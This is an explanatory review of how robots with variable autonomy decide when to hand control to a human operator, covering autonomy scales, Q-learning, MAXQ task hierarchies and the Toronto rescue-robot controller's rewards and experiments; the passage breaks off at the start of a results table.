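# Learning when a robot should hand control to a human: reinforcement learning and neural approaches to switching autonomy levels

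## Levels of autonomy and the problem of when to switch

A robot with variable autonomy can change, in the middle of a task, how much it does for itself and how much a person does for it. For example, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, sent a Pioneer-3DX, a wheeled robot with a camera and a laser range finder, through university offices in a mock disaster search. The operator, the person who can drive, guide or correct the robot, sat elsewhere with a laptop, a joypad and a mouse. The operator could steer the robot directly with the joypad, or use the mouse to click a point on a map and have the robot plan a route and drive there by itself. A button on the joypad switched between the two.

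Autonomous navigation and joypad control fail at different moments. Shiny surfaces in the building interfered with the laser, and a box missing from the map narrowed one office doorway, so the autonomous navigation slowed or got stuck there. The operator sometimes had to stop to sketch the locations of victims and hazards on a paper floor plan, and a robot under joypad control stands still while the operator draws. A switching policy is the rule that decides who drives when, whether a person wrote it or a program learned it. Each transfer of control, in either direction, is a handoff.

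The problem matters in practice. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi, plant workers in hazmat suits drove robots for hours with only brief training. The robots had autonomous functions, but Chiou and colleagues point out that the workers did not trust them and drove by hand throughout.

### Levels of autonomy

A robot's level of autonomy is how much it decides for itself. Levels range from teleoperation, in which the operator directly controls the robot's movements, to full autonomy. Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014) describe this range in *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review of farm robots, uses a ten-point scale from earlier work on automation. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the robot suggests a decision, which the person can accept or replace with another. At level 6 the robot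 allows a limited time for a veto and then acts, and at level 10 it decides and acts alone. The difference between levels 4 and 6 is important because, at level 6, an operator who is busy with something else approves the robot's next action by default.

Robots in the field tend to have only a few levels of autonomy. *MOSAIC* (2026), a control framework for teams of different robots, keeps each robot autonomous whenever possible and gives the operator two main ways to take more control. One is to send a robot to a target position or trigger a ready-made behaviour, and the other is to drive it directly. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of remotely driven ground robots, describes four modes and treats them as points on a continuum, since real systems often mix them.

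Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) object to measuring autonomy on a single scale. In *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, they reviewed 500 papers and found 235 that stated or implied a definition of autonomy, 178 of which defined it at least partly by how little the operator is involved. They argue that this groups unlike robots together. A teleoperated robot and a swarm of drones may both keep an operator busy, but the swarm pursues its own goals while the teleoperated robot would sit idle without its operator. Their objection seems right for robots in general, but the operator's involvement is what matters when deciding when to switch, because a handoff takes the operator's time.

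### Switching and blending

Switching puts one party in control at a time; an older name for it is traded control. Blending mixes the two sets of commands at every instant. Selvaggio, Cognetti and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomy in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, give the usual form, a weighted sum:

u = w · u_h + (1 − w) · u_a

Here u_h is the operator's command, u_a is the autonomous controller's command, u is the command the robot carries out, and w is the operator's share, from 0 to 1. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) fixes w at 0.5, so the joypad and the obstacle-avoidance software count equally.

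The operator has full control when w is 1, and the robot has full control when w is 0. Formally, switching is blending that uses only these two values, and *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) classifies it this way. Dragan and Srinivasa's *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012) also counts an all-or-nothing switch as one of several ways to combine a person's input with a robot's prediction of what the person wants.

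Blending two safe plans can produce an unsafe one. If the operator steers left around a pillar in a corridor and the autonomous controller steers right, the average of their paths runs straight into the pillar. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) makes this point about averaged trajectories, and *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) adds that it can be very hard to predict when such an unsafe blend will occur. Switching avoids this problem because the robot follows only one party's plan at a time. Its weak point is the handoff, which can come in the middle of a manoeuvre that the new driver did not start. Chiou and colleagues also point out that the operator cannot control the mix in most blending systems, whereas in their switching system the operator and the software could each override the other.

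Researchers study blending more often than traded control. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues sorted 195 robotics papers from 2020 to 2024 by method, placing some under several headings. They found 32 on input blending and 12 on traded control. Reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards, appeared in 20 papers, and its use grew sharply in the final year.

### Who may start a switch

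In a human-initiative system, only the operator can change the level of autonomy. This is easy to build and leaves the person in charge, but choosing the level is itself work, a criticism recorded in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018). The operator also most needs to hand over control when another job has taken all their attention, which is when they are badly placed to notice that need.

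In a robot-initiative system, only the software can switch autonomy levels, and the operator has to accept its choice. In a mixed-initiative system, either can switch. Each arrangement has several names. *A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (Contreras, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2024), for example, lists "adjustable autonomy" for human-initiative systems and "sliding autonomy" for systems in which the machine makes the change.

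Mixed initiative sometimes offers the best of both, but because the operator and the software have equal authority, they can conflict over control. In the mock disaster search, some operators left the expected path to look more closely at a hazard sign. The switching software, an expert-written rule that compared the robot's speed toward its goal with an ideal speed, detected poor progress and switched to autonomous navigation. The operators had not finished looking, so they took control back.

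A help request is a gentler form of robot initiative, in which the robot signals for the operator to step in and the operator may or may not respond. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, used such a robot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot that explored on its own and alerted a person, who then judged whether to place a waypoint for it. No one loses control against their will, but an alert takes attention even from an operator who decides not to act.

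### The appeal of a fixed rule

Most people would probably first think of a switching policy like "call the operator if the robot has stopped". Jiang and colleagues compared their learned policy with a precise version of this rule, which raises an alert when the robot has moved less than 0.04 metres for more than 12 seconds. Such a rule needs only enough data to set two numbers, and anyone can check it. The operator can also quickly see what triggered the alert, and people in the study said that they themselves watched for the robot standing still, slowing down or returning to places it had already been.

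A rule based only on whether the robot has stopped omits nearly all the other information relevant to switching. A robot may be standing still because its planner is about to find a way round, or because it is wedged under a desk. A robot driving in circles does not trigger the rule, so Jiang and colleagues added a second one that fires when the explored area has not grown for 10 seconds. Measuring progress toward a goal instead of motion is also ambiguous. Chiou and colleagues compare a robot that sits idle because its operator is busy with one that its operator is reversing out of a corner. Both make equally poor progress toward the goal, but giving control to the autonomous navigation helps in the first case and may cause a collision in the second.

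A designer can fix each of these gaps by adding another condition, but the robot's motion alone doesn't show whether the operator would do better than the robot. In the user study by Jiang and colleagues, twenty people each supervised the Spot under both policies, among other conditions. The fixed rules produced an average of 17.0 alerts per ten-minute session, and the learned policy produced 10.7. Fewer than half of the fixed-rule alerts (47%) led to an intervention followed by real progress, compared with 63% for the learned policy. Both differences only just reached statistical significance, so their exact size is uncertain.

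### Switching as a decision problem

A better policy has to weigh what is likely to follow from each choice. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which has four parts:

- states, such as the robot's position, its recent progress, the obstacles nearby and whether the operator is busy;
- actions, here "carry on" and "ask";
- transition probabilities, the chance that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state;
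- rewards, numbers that a designer attaches to what happens, positive for progress and negative for damage or for taking up someone's time.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state therefore has to include anything from the past that matters, such as how long the robot has been standing still. The robot can't observe all of the state. No sensor on it measures the operator's skill, for example, so Jiang and colleagues use a partially observable MDP, a variant in which the policy works from incomplete observations of the state.

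The objective, the quantity that the policy should make as large as possible, is usually the total of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29. γ affects handoffs because asking for help usually brings a small penalty now and a benefit later. A policy with a very low γ will avoid the penalty and let the robot get stuck.

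The Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the expected total discounted reward after taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on. The hard part is finding the Q-values. Once they are available, the robot only has to compare Q(s, carry on) with Q(s, ask) and take the action with the larger value.

Q-learning finds them from experience. The method starts with arbitrary values and corrects one of them after every step. Suppose that in state s the robot took action a, received reward r and ended up in state s′. The update is:

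Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The first two terms in the bracket, the reward received and the discounted value of the best next action, add up to a new estimate of the action's value. Subtracting the old estimate gives the error, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error each update corrects. The formula omits the transition probabilities because the steps the robot takes already reflect them.

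Larger problems need refinements. Jiang and colleagues add up the rewards from several steps before using an estimated value, and they replace the table of Q-values with a neural network. MAXQ, an older method, splits the task into a tree of subtasks and divides the Q-value in the same way.

### Learning from rewards or from recorded handoffs

Another way to learn a policy from data is to record people switching control and train a model to reproduce their timing. This is supervised learning, with the moments of switching as labels. It needs no reward function, so nobody has to specify how heavily to weigh a collision or a minute of the operator's time. The operators' own behaviour sets those weights implicitly.

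Chiou and colleagues tried a very small version of this. They had recordings of operators who could switch autonomy levels freely, along with a running measure of how far the robot's speed fell short of the ideal. They replayed the recordings through a simple switcher that changes the level whenever the smoothed shortfall passes a threshold. They then searched for the settings whose switches came closest in time to the operators' switches, penalising any that matched none of them. The best threshold was 0.07 metres per second. In a pilot with a few people, the resulting switcher changed control far too often, and they replaced it with a rule that included some expert knowledge.

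The failure may show little more than that one threshold on one signal is a crude model. But the labels were also flawed. The same group's earlier analysis had found that operators switch partly because performance is falling, partly because they foresee trouble, and partly because they prefer one way of driving. The recording doesn't mark the reason for each switch, so a model that copies the handoffs copies the operators' preferences along with their judgement.

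Learning from rewards avoids this problem by scoring what followed a handoff, regardless of why the handoff happened. But it needs experience of both choices in similar situations. A robot that always asks for help at a doorway gathers no evidence about whether it could have managed alone. Trying both choices can be dangerous or frustrate the operator, so some systems use offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded experience without acting during training. Both approaches are exposed to distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the robot meets in use. If the recordings come from expert operators in tunnels, the values learned from them may be wrong for a novice in an office.

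### A break-even calculation

A single decision with invented numbers shows how the pieces fit together. A robot faces a cluttered doorway. On its own it gets through with probability 0.7, and with the operator driving, the probability is 0.95. Getting through is worth 10, failing costs 20, and asking the operator costs 3 whatever happens. The attempt ends there, so discounting plays no part. The two Q-values are:

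Q(carry on) = 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

Q(ask) = 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 − 3 = 5.5

The robot should ask, because the operator's attempt is worth 8.5 before subtracting the penalty for asking, which is 7.5 more than the robot's own attempt. If the penalty were greater than 7.5, the robot should act on its own. The 7.5 is the gap between the two success rates, 0.25, multiplied by the gap in value between success and failure, 30. A rule about stopping that considers only the robot's chance of failure therefore leaves out how much the operator would improve on that chance and how much better success is than failure.

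| Change to the example | Carry on | Ask | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5.5 | Ask |
| Asking costs 8 | 1 | 0.5 | Carry on |
| Operator succeeds with probability 0.75 | 1 | −0.5 | Carry on |
| Robot alone succeeds with probability 0.9 | 7 | 5.5 | Carry on |

The third row shows an unskilled operator. The robot is as likely to fail as before and still should not ask. The calculation also changes if the operator may not answer. If the robot incurs the penalty of 3 for every request and has to continue alone when nobody responds, asking is worthwhile only if the chance of a response is above 0.4.

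The probabilities have to come from data, and Q-learning would estimate them indirectly. With a learning rate α of 0.1 and a starting value of 0 for carrying on, one success moves the estimate to 1, and a failure straight after moves it to −1.1. Over hundreds of doorways the estimate fluctuates around the true value of 1, but a handful of attempts is much less informative. With a penalty of 3 for asking, the robot should carry on if its own success rate is above 0.85 and ask if it is below. Fourteen successes in twenty attempts suggest a rate of 0.7, but a robot whose true rate is 0.85 would do that badly or worse about one time in fifteen.

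The penalty for failure can't be learned from driving data. A designer has to choose it for each job. Suppose stalling carries a penalty of 20 in an empty car park and 50 in the only corridor of a burning building, while asking a human for help carries a penalty of 8 in both places. With the same success rates, the robot in the car park should carry on and the robot in the corridor should ask.

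## How MAXQ makes asking the operator one of the robot's subtasks

The robot at the doorway had one decision to make, but a rescue robot in a collapsed building has to decide which part of the building to search, where to go within it, whether a patch of skin colour in the camera image is a person, and which way to turn. It may need the operator's help with several of these decisions. A single table of Q-values for every combination of map, robot position and possible victim would be far too large to learn.

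A laboratory at the University of Toronto dealt with this by building its rescue controller on MAXQ and its tree of subtasks. The first version, described in Doroodgar and Nejat's *A hierarchical reinforcement learning based control architecture for semi-autonomous rescue robots* (2010), was designed to have the robot learn both which rescue task to do next and whether the robot or the operator should do it. The choice between robot and operator is another branch of the same tree.

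### A tree of subtasks

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) introduces the method with a taxi on a grid of 25 squares. A passenger waits at one of four marked squares and wants to go to one of the four. The taxi can move north, south, east or west, and can pick up the passenger or put them down. The reward is −1 for every action, 20 for a delivery, and −10 for trying to pick up or put down the passenger in the wrong place. The taxi can be in 25 positions, the passenger can be in five places (the four marked squares and the taxi itself), and there are four destinations, which makes 500 states.

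The programmer divides this job into four subtasks. Root is the whole job, and it can call Get (fetch the passenger) or Put (deliver the passenger). Get can call Navigate or the pick-up action, and Put can call Navigate or the put-down action. Navigate uses the four moves to reach a target square. Get and Put share the same Navigate, so whatever the taxi learns about driving to the red square while fetching passengers also applies when it delivers them.

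For each subtask, the programmer specifies when it ends, which actions or smaller subtasks it may call (its children), and a pseudo-reward, which is an extra score based on how it ends. A parent calls a child like a subroutine, the child runs until its ending condition holds, and the parent chooses again. MAXQ learns which child each subtask should call, but it cannot learn the tree of subtasks itself.

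Each subtask is its own semi-Markov decision process, meaning a Markov decision process in which a single choice, such as "navigate to the red square", may take many steps. The reward for choosing a child subtask is the total reward the robot receives while that subtask runs.

### Splitting the Q-value

The Q-value splits along the same lines as the task:

Q(parent, s, child) = V(child, s) + C(parent, s, child)

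V(child, s) is the total reward expected while the child runs, starting from state s. The completion function, C(parent, s, child), is the total reward expected from when the child ends until the parent ends. For a rescue robot deciding whether to drive round a rubble pile, V covers the drive and C covers the rest of the exploration.

If the child is a single action, V is the expected immediate reward. If the child is a subtask, V is the Q-value of the first choice under that subtask's policy, which splits into another V and another C. The recursion continues down to a single action at the bottom of the tree.

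Dietterich works this through for a taxi one square south of the red square, where the passenger is waiting to go to the blue one. The best plan is one move, a pick-up, seven moves and a put-down. That makes ten actions and a delivery, so the state is worth 20 − 10 = 10. The tree arrives at the same number in pieces:

| Piece | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| V(North) | The move north | −1 |
| C(Navigate, North) | What remains of Navigate after that move | 0 |
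| C(Get, Navigate) | What remains of Get after arriving: the pick-up | −1 |
| C(Root, Get) | What remains of the job: eight actions and the delivery | 12 |
| Total | | 10 |

The learning algorithm has to store only the V values of single actions and the C values of subtasks. In its simplest form, with all pseudo-rewards at zero, it makes this correction each time a child ends:

C(parent, s, child) ← (1 − α) C(parent, s, child) + α γ^N V(parent, s′)

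Here s′ is the state in which the child ended and N is the number of steps it took. This is the same correction as in Q-learning, with the same learning rate α, except that the discount factor γ is raised to the power N to account for the child's N steps. Suppose C(Root, Get) starts at 0, the rest of the job is currently estimated to be worth 12, α is 0.1, and there is no discounting. The first correction then raises C(Root, Get) to 1.2.

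### Leaving out what a subtask does not need

Splitting the values in this way takes more memory at first. An ordinary Q-table for the taxi has 3,000 entries, one for each of six actions in each of 500 states. The MAXQ tree needs 14,000 because it stores separate values at every level and, within Navigate, for every target.

The saving comes from state abstraction, which lets a subtask ignore part of the state. The way to the red square is the same whether or not a passenger is on board, so Navigate can ignore the passenger. That alone cuts its entries from 8,000 to 400. The whole tree then needs 632 entries, about a fifth of the ordinary table. The ordinary table can't use state abstraction this way, because each of its entries covers the whole rest of the job, which depends on the passenger's destination.

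If rewards are not discounted, Root's estimate of what follows Get can leave out the taxi's starting position, because the taxi is always at the passenger's square when Get ends. Discounting removes this saving, because a longer drive to the passenger makes the later delivery worth less. The rescue controller's equations include a discount factor, so the saving is not generally available there.

A subtask can safely ignore a variable only if that variable affects neither the rewards inside the subtask nor how the relevant part of the state changes. In an example from Dietterich, the taxi can run out of fuel, which ends the trip with a penalty of 20. The fuel level has no bearing on how to drive to a square, but the penalty arrives during a drive, so Navigate's values can't predict it without the fuel level. Dietterich's solution is for the programmer to assign the penalty to Root, which decides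 when to refuel.

An operator's attention is like fuel in this respect. Suppose designers wanted to penalise a robot for occupying the operator while other robots wait. A navigation subtask whose state includes only nearby obstacles would receive that penalty at seemingly random moments. The designers would have to add the queue of waiting robots to that subtask's state or handle the penalty higher up the task tree.

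### Pseudo-rewards and locally best choices

The pseudo-reward distinguishes good endings of a subtask from bad ones. Dietterich generally sets it to 0 when the subtask ends in a goal state and to a fixed penalty, such as −100, when it ends in any other state. The pseudo-reward influences what the subtask learns to do, but the algorithm keeps a second set of completion values without it, so that parent tasks' values are calculated only from real rewards.

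Pseudo-rewards are easy to get wrong. Dietterich describes a robot that has to leave a left-hand room by one of two doors and reach a goal in the right-hand room, with a reward of -1 for each move. A subtask called Exit ends at either door, with a pseudo-reward of 0 at both. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one, but the pseudo-rewards don't reflect this difference, so Exit sends the robot to whichever door is nearer. If the robot is two moves from the lower door and four from the upper, it leaves by the lower door and reaches the goal in eight moves, although the other route takes six.

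Each subtask in this example has the best policy for its own rewards, given the behaviour of its children. Dietterich calls the combined policy recursively optimal. It may earn less total reward than the hierarchically optimal policy, which earns the most of any policy the tree allows. Similarly, on a shopping trip, the nearest shop may be the best place to buy milk, but a more distant one that also sells film is better if the list includes both. Even the hierarchically optimal policy may earn less than the best policy overall, because the programmer's tree may rule that one out.

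A programmer can fix the two-door case by setting the pseudo-rewards to the true values of standing at each door, −2 at the upper and −6 at the lower. The robot then compares 4 + 2 with 2 + 6 and goes to the upper door. But finding those values already means solving much of the problem. Another method starts from guesses and revises them, but it has to solve the whole problem again each time and is not always faster than learning without the task tree.

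A badly chosen ending for a subtask can make the robot loop forever, not just lengthen its route. If the robot can also move west, and the right-hand subtask counts leaving the room as a success, the robot may go back out through the nearest door. The left-hand subtask then sends it in again, and the cycle repeats.

MAXQ accepts the weaker kind of optimality because a subtask that doesn't depend on why it was called can serve several parent tasks and ignore most of the state. Dietterich proves that the learning algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy if the robot observes the complete state, the learning rate shrinks suitably and the robot keeps trying every action.

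### The rescue robot's tree

The Toronto group first used MAXQ for a single robot. In *A Learning-Based Semi-Autonomous Controller for Robotic Exploration of Unknown Disaster Scenes* (2014), Doroodgar, Liu and Nejat added a way of choosing directions to explore and tested the controller in simulation and on a physical robot. In *Investigating Human-Robot Teams for Learning-Based Semi-autonomous Control* (2018), Hong, Igharoro and colleagues used the same task tree for simulated teams of up to 20 robots under one operator. Each robot has its own copy of the tree, and all the copies share one Root.

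| Subtask | What the policy sees | What it can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Whether there are potential victims; whether each sub-scene is unexplored, being explored or explored; the maps | Which sub-scene to search |
| Search Sub-scene | Potential victims there; the robots' positions; their merged map; what the other robots are doing | Navigate to Unvisited Regions, Victim Identification, or leave |
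| Navigate to Unvisited Regions | The robots' positions; the merged map; what the other robots are doing | Navigate, or stand by, which ends the exploration |
| Victim Identification | The potential victim's position; the map | Navigate, or tag the victim on the map |
| Navigate | The eight cells around the robot; the depth profile of the rubble; the desired direction; the potential victim's position | Rotate, move forward or move back |

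Root sends robots to sub-scenes, which are isolated regions of the disaster site. Within each one, a robot alternates between covering new ground and checking possible victims, which the software finds by detecting skin in the camera image. Both jobs call Navigate to do the driving, as Get and Put do in the taxi problem.

Navigate has the most heavily abstracted state. The mapping software fits a plane to the 3D readings for each patch of ground and uses the slope to decide whether the robot can cross it. It labels cells as open, climbable, non-climbable or containing a victim. Eight cells with four possible labels each can form 65,536 patterns, while a map of just ten cells by ten could form about 10⁶⁰. Other variables multiply the 65,536, but the total doesn't depend on the size of the building.

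Such a narrow view can cause the two-door problem. A robot that takes the easiest way round a rubble pile may come out on the side away from the unexplored ground. The designers reduce this risk by passing information down the tree. Navigate to Unvisited Regions computes a desired direction from the frontier between known and unknown ground, and that direction is part of the state for Navigate. The rewards for Navigate also favour new ground in that direction. These hand-designed measures do some of what correct pseudo-rewards would do.

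### Where the operator comes in

A strict subroutine such as Navigate returns control to its parent only when it ends, which may never happen if the robot is wedged in rubble. The task tree therefore needs a way out from inside the failing task, and Human Control provides it.

There are two Human Control subtasks. Low Level Human Control lets the operator take over Navigate and drive the robot with a gamepad. High Level Human Control lets the operator take over Navigate to Unvisited Regions and Victim Identification, and decide where to explore or whether an object is a victim. In Hong and colleagues' equations, Search Sub-scene can choose only to explore, identify a victim or leave. It cannot choose Human Control, which implies that requests for help come from lower in the tree, where the difficulty arises.

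The controller asks for help when a robot is stuck or uncertain whether it has found a victim. The interface then alerts the operator and changes the robot's status from automatic to manual once the operator takes over. The operator can drive only one robot at a time, while the other robots continue working. The operator can also take control without waiting for a request, and hands it back with a single input. This makes the system mixed-initiative, in the sense used earlier, although the robot can only request a handoff to the operator, not force one.

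After freeing the robot from a corner, the operator can keep driving, for example through a gap into a side room. The software records the operator's actions in the same occupancy map that the robot uses, so the controller works from the updated map when the operator hands back control. The cells along the operator's route then count as visited and the frontier has moved, so Navigate to Unvisited Regions may choose a different direction from the one that led the robot into trouble.

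This can change the robot's behaviour without changing any Q-value, because the map is part of the state the robot uses to choose what to do. It also differs from imitation, in which a model would learn to steer as the operator did. Hong and colleagues say the controller learns from the operator's experience as well as its own. They specify the map's role in this, but give no equation for turning the operator's driving into new values.

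Hong and colleagues also list no separate state variables for Human Control, and none of their other variables describes the operator. A robot's state records whether its teammates in the same sub-scene are exploring, identifying a victim or leaving, but not whether the operator is helping one of them. The policy therefore cannot tell an idle operator from one who is busy freeing another robot. They mention an earlier system for drones that graded its requests from critical to non-critical, which at least lets an operator choose which drone to help first.

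### The rewards

Hong and colleagues take their rewards from an earlier controller for robot teams, described in *Multirobot Cooperative Learning for Semiautonomous Control in Urban Search and Rescue Applications* (Liu and Nejat, 2016). The designers chose the rewards to encourage desirable changes of state and set their size according to the likely benefits and drawbacks.

| Subtask | Event | Reward |
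|---|---|---|
| Root | Complete the mission | +100 |
| Search Sub-scene | Leave after exploring it | +50 |
| Search Sub-scene | Leave while accessible cells are still unknown | −10 |
| Navigate to Unvisited Regions | Stand by after exploring every unvisited region | +10 |
| Navigate to Unvisited Regions | Stand by while accessible regions remain | −10 |
| Victim Identification | Tag a victim correctly | +10 |
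| Victim Identification | Tag something that is not a victim | −10 |
| Navigate | Move into an unvisited region in the desired direction | +15 |
| Navigate | Avoid an obstacle | +10 |
| Navigate | Hit an obstacle, a victim or another robot | −20 |
| Navigate | Revisit explored ground repeatedly | −1 |
| Human Control | Request help when necessary | +10 |
| Human Control | Request help unnecessarily | −10 |

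Robots that search a sub-scene together share the reward for leaving it. When five robots finish a sub-scene, each earns 10, the same reward a robot gets for one necessary request to the operator.

Hong and colleagues illustrate the lowest level with a robot that has an obstacle it can't climb directly ahead. The cells to its left, right and rear are open, and there is unvisited ground to the left and right. The example in their text uses +10 for unvisited ground and −25 for a collision, where their table has +15 and −20. The choice comes out the same with either set:

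| Action | What counts | With the example's figures | With the table's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate | Avoids the obstacle, leads to new ground, turns within a visited cell | 10 + 10 − 1 = 19 | 10 + 15 − 1 = 24 |
| Move forward | Hits the obstacle | −25 | −20 |
| Move back | Avoids the obstacle, enters a visited cell | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

Rotating scores 10 points higher with the first set and 15 higher with the second. This comparison is simplified because it covers only immediate rewards and counts the reward for new ground towards the rotation, even though the robot reaches that ground by driving forward afterwards. The full calculation would put that later reward in the completion function.

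The example also shows that the exact wording of a reward matters. Backing away from an obstacle earns 9. If the software gave the +10 for avoidance every time, a robot could back away, roll forward over visited ground for −1, and back away again, gaining 8 per round trip without exploring. The trained robots covered their whole scenes, so they evidently did not settle into this loop, but the table alone does not rule it out.

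Hong and colleagues trained the controller in a simulator. For a team of ten robots, the rewards levelled off after about 408,000 individual actions over 20 runs through simulated disaster sites, or roughly 2,000 actions per robot per run. Dietterich's proof does not guarantee this result, because it assumes one learner that observes the complete state, while these robots share a site they have not yet mapped. Hong and colleagues do not say who or what answered the requests for help during training.

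### What counts as a necessary request

Suppose a request has probability p of being necessary. Its expected reward is:

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This is positive when p is above one half, so the two rewards alone favour asking whenever help is more likely to be necessary than not. The threshold is one half because the reward and the penalty are the same size. In general, if a necessary request earns b and an unnecessary one loses c, the threshold is c / (b + c). Raising the penalty to 40 would move the threshold to 0.8.

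The robot does not weigh the request alone, however. It compares complete Q-values, which include what happens while the operator drives and everything after that. Write A for all of this apart from the request reward, and B for the Q-value of carrying on. The robot should ask when 20p − 10 + A is greater than B, or:

p > 1/2 + (B − A) / 20

In the doorway example, the robot gets through alone with probability 0.7, the operator's attempt is worth 8.5, and the robot's own attempt is worth 1. Suppose a request counts as necessary if the robot would have failed alone, so that p is 0.3. The request reward is then 20 × 0.3 − 10 = −4. The robot should still ask, because asking is worth 8.5 − 4 = 4.5 in total and carrying on alone is worth 1. Equivalently, p is above the threshold, which the operator's advantage has lowered from 1/2 to 1/2 − 7.5/20 = 0.125.

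That calculation needed a definition of "necessary", and the reward table doesn't supply one. Being stuck and being unsure about a victim are the two conditions that Hong and colleagues name, but they give no numerical test for either. A designer could settle the question in several ways:

- **By a visible sign.** A request is necessary if the robot has not moved for a set number of seconds. The robot can measure this itself, so p is always 0 or 1, and the rewards push the policy towards the fixed stopping rule that learning was meant to improve on.
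- **By what would have happened.** A request is necessary if the robot would have failed alone. A simulator can check this by running the same moment again without help, but a real disaster site can't.
- **By the result.** A request is necessary if the robot makes progress once the operator takes over. This is easy to record, but the same request then earns +10 with a skilled operator and −10 with a clumsy one.

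If a robot has stood still for the set time and asks for help just before its planner would have found a way round, it earns +10 under the first definition and −10 under the second.

For victims, the definition of a necessary request can almost entirely determine when the robot asks for help. Let k be the robot's confidence that an object is a victim. Tagging the object has an expected reward of 10k − 10(1 − k), or 20k − 10, which is below 10 unless the robot is certain. A necessary request earns 10, so on immediate rewards asking beats tagging wherever the designers count the robot as uncertain. Elsewhere, a request earns −10, and tagging is at least as good. If the designers set the cut-off at a confidence of 0.8, the robot learns to ask below 0.8 and tag above it, so training only reproduces the switching point they chose.

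A positive reward for asking also weakens the robot's incentive to avoid getting stuck. The table has a penalty of 20 for a collision but none for getting stuck, so a robot that gets stuck without a collision and then calls the operator earns 10, the same as a robot that avoids the obstacle. Setting the reward for a necessary request to 0 would remove this effect. A stuck robot would still have reason to ask, because the completion function would account for the exploration that can continue once the operator has freed it. It would probably learn to ask more slowly, since the benefit arrives many steps after the request, while the +10 arrives at once.

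The two rewards also don't depend on how long the operator will be busy. A necessary request earns 10 whether freeing the robot takes five seconds or five minutes. If two robots in a team of 20 get stuck at the same moment, both requests are necessary and earn 10, although the operator can drive only one robot while the other waits.

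## What the rescue-robot experiments found

Between 2010 and 2019 the Toronto group extended its rescue controller from a single robot to simulated teams of 20. The experiments give good evidence that the robots search faster and more completely than a person driving them by hand, but little evidence about whether the robots learned to ask for help at the right moments.

### From one robot to a cooperating team

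In 2010, Doroodgar and Nejat based the choice between robot and operator on which could do a task more quickly and efficiently, without endangering victims, rescue workers or the robot. This resembles the doorway calculation, which also depended on how much better the operator would do. They tested one robot in an unfamiliar, cluttered scene, and called these experiments preliminary.

Liu, Nejat and Doroodgar's *Learning based semi-autonomous control for robots in urban search and rescue* (2012) applied the controller to a team of robots. Each robot learned from its teammates' experience as well as its own, but the robots did not yet cooperate.

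In 2014 Doroodgar and colleagues returned to a single robot. Their method for choosing directions classified the regions around the robot, and the rubble piles inside them, to widen the search. They varied the size and layout of the scenes in simulated and physical tests, and found that the controller could handle new scenes. This is encouraging evidence about distribution shift, since no two collapsed buildings are alike. However, finishing a search of an unfamiliar scene doesn't show whether the robot drove well or called the operator whenever it had trouble.

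In 2016, Liu and Nejat made the robots cooperate to shorten the search and find as many victims as possible. Hong and colleagues use the same approach and give the equations. Each robot estimates a subtask's value based on what its teammates in the same sub-scene are doing. For example, exploring may be worth less when three teammates are already exploring than when all three are checking possible victims. With four teammates and three possible subtasks each, there are up to 81 combinations to learn about. The controller then adds up the robots' Q-values to get a value for the team.

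By this point the condition for requesting help had narrowed. Liu and Nejat's robots request it when they determine that they cannot do an assigned task effectively on their own. Hong and colleagues still describe the aim as giving each task to whoever would do it best, but their controller requests help only when a robot is stuck or unsure about a victim. So a robot that is slow but not stuck carries on, even if the operator is idle and could do the job in half the time. This makes sense when 20 robots share one operator, but it is harder to justify for a single robot.

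A University of Toronto thesis, *Semi-autonomous Control of Multi-robot Teams in Urban Search and Rescue Applications*, extends the work to teams of different kinds of robots. It adds a supervisory layer that assigns tasks according to each robot's size, mobility and sensors, and adjusts when a robot fails or needs repair. The layer deals more with which robot should do a task than with when a person should do it.

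### Twenty-one operators and up to twenty robots

In the largest experiment, published online in 2018 and in print in 2019, Hong and colleagues studied how many robots one person can handle. Earlier studies suggested that performance drops once an operator teleoperates more than about eight robots, and most controllers with some autonomy had been used with no more than 12 robots per operator.

Twenty-one engineering students aged 23 to 36 took part, none of whom had driven a rescue robot. After ten minutes of training, each student ran eight trials in USARSim, a rescue simulator built on a video-game engine. Each student controlled teams of 5, 10, 15 and 20 robots, once in semi-autonomous mode and once by teleoperation. Half the students started with teleoperation, the team sizes came in random order, and students rested for three days on average before changing modes. They had to cover as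 much ground and find as many victims as they could, with no time limit. Concrete piles and overturned furniture filled 60% to 75% of each sub-scene.

The controller was already trained when these trials began. The training curve for the ten-robot team levelled off after about 407,697 actions, but it shows only total reward, so it doesn't show whether the requests for help became better timed or the robots just drove better. The controller also kept learning during the experiment to adapt to each new scene, and Hong and colleagues do not say whether it kept what it had learned from one student to the next.

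| Robots | Scene (m²) | Time, semi-autonomous (s) | Time, teleoperated (s) | Collisions, semi-autonomous | Collisions, teleoperated | Ground covered, teleoperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 288 | 101 | 319 | 0.3 | 10.8 | 93% |
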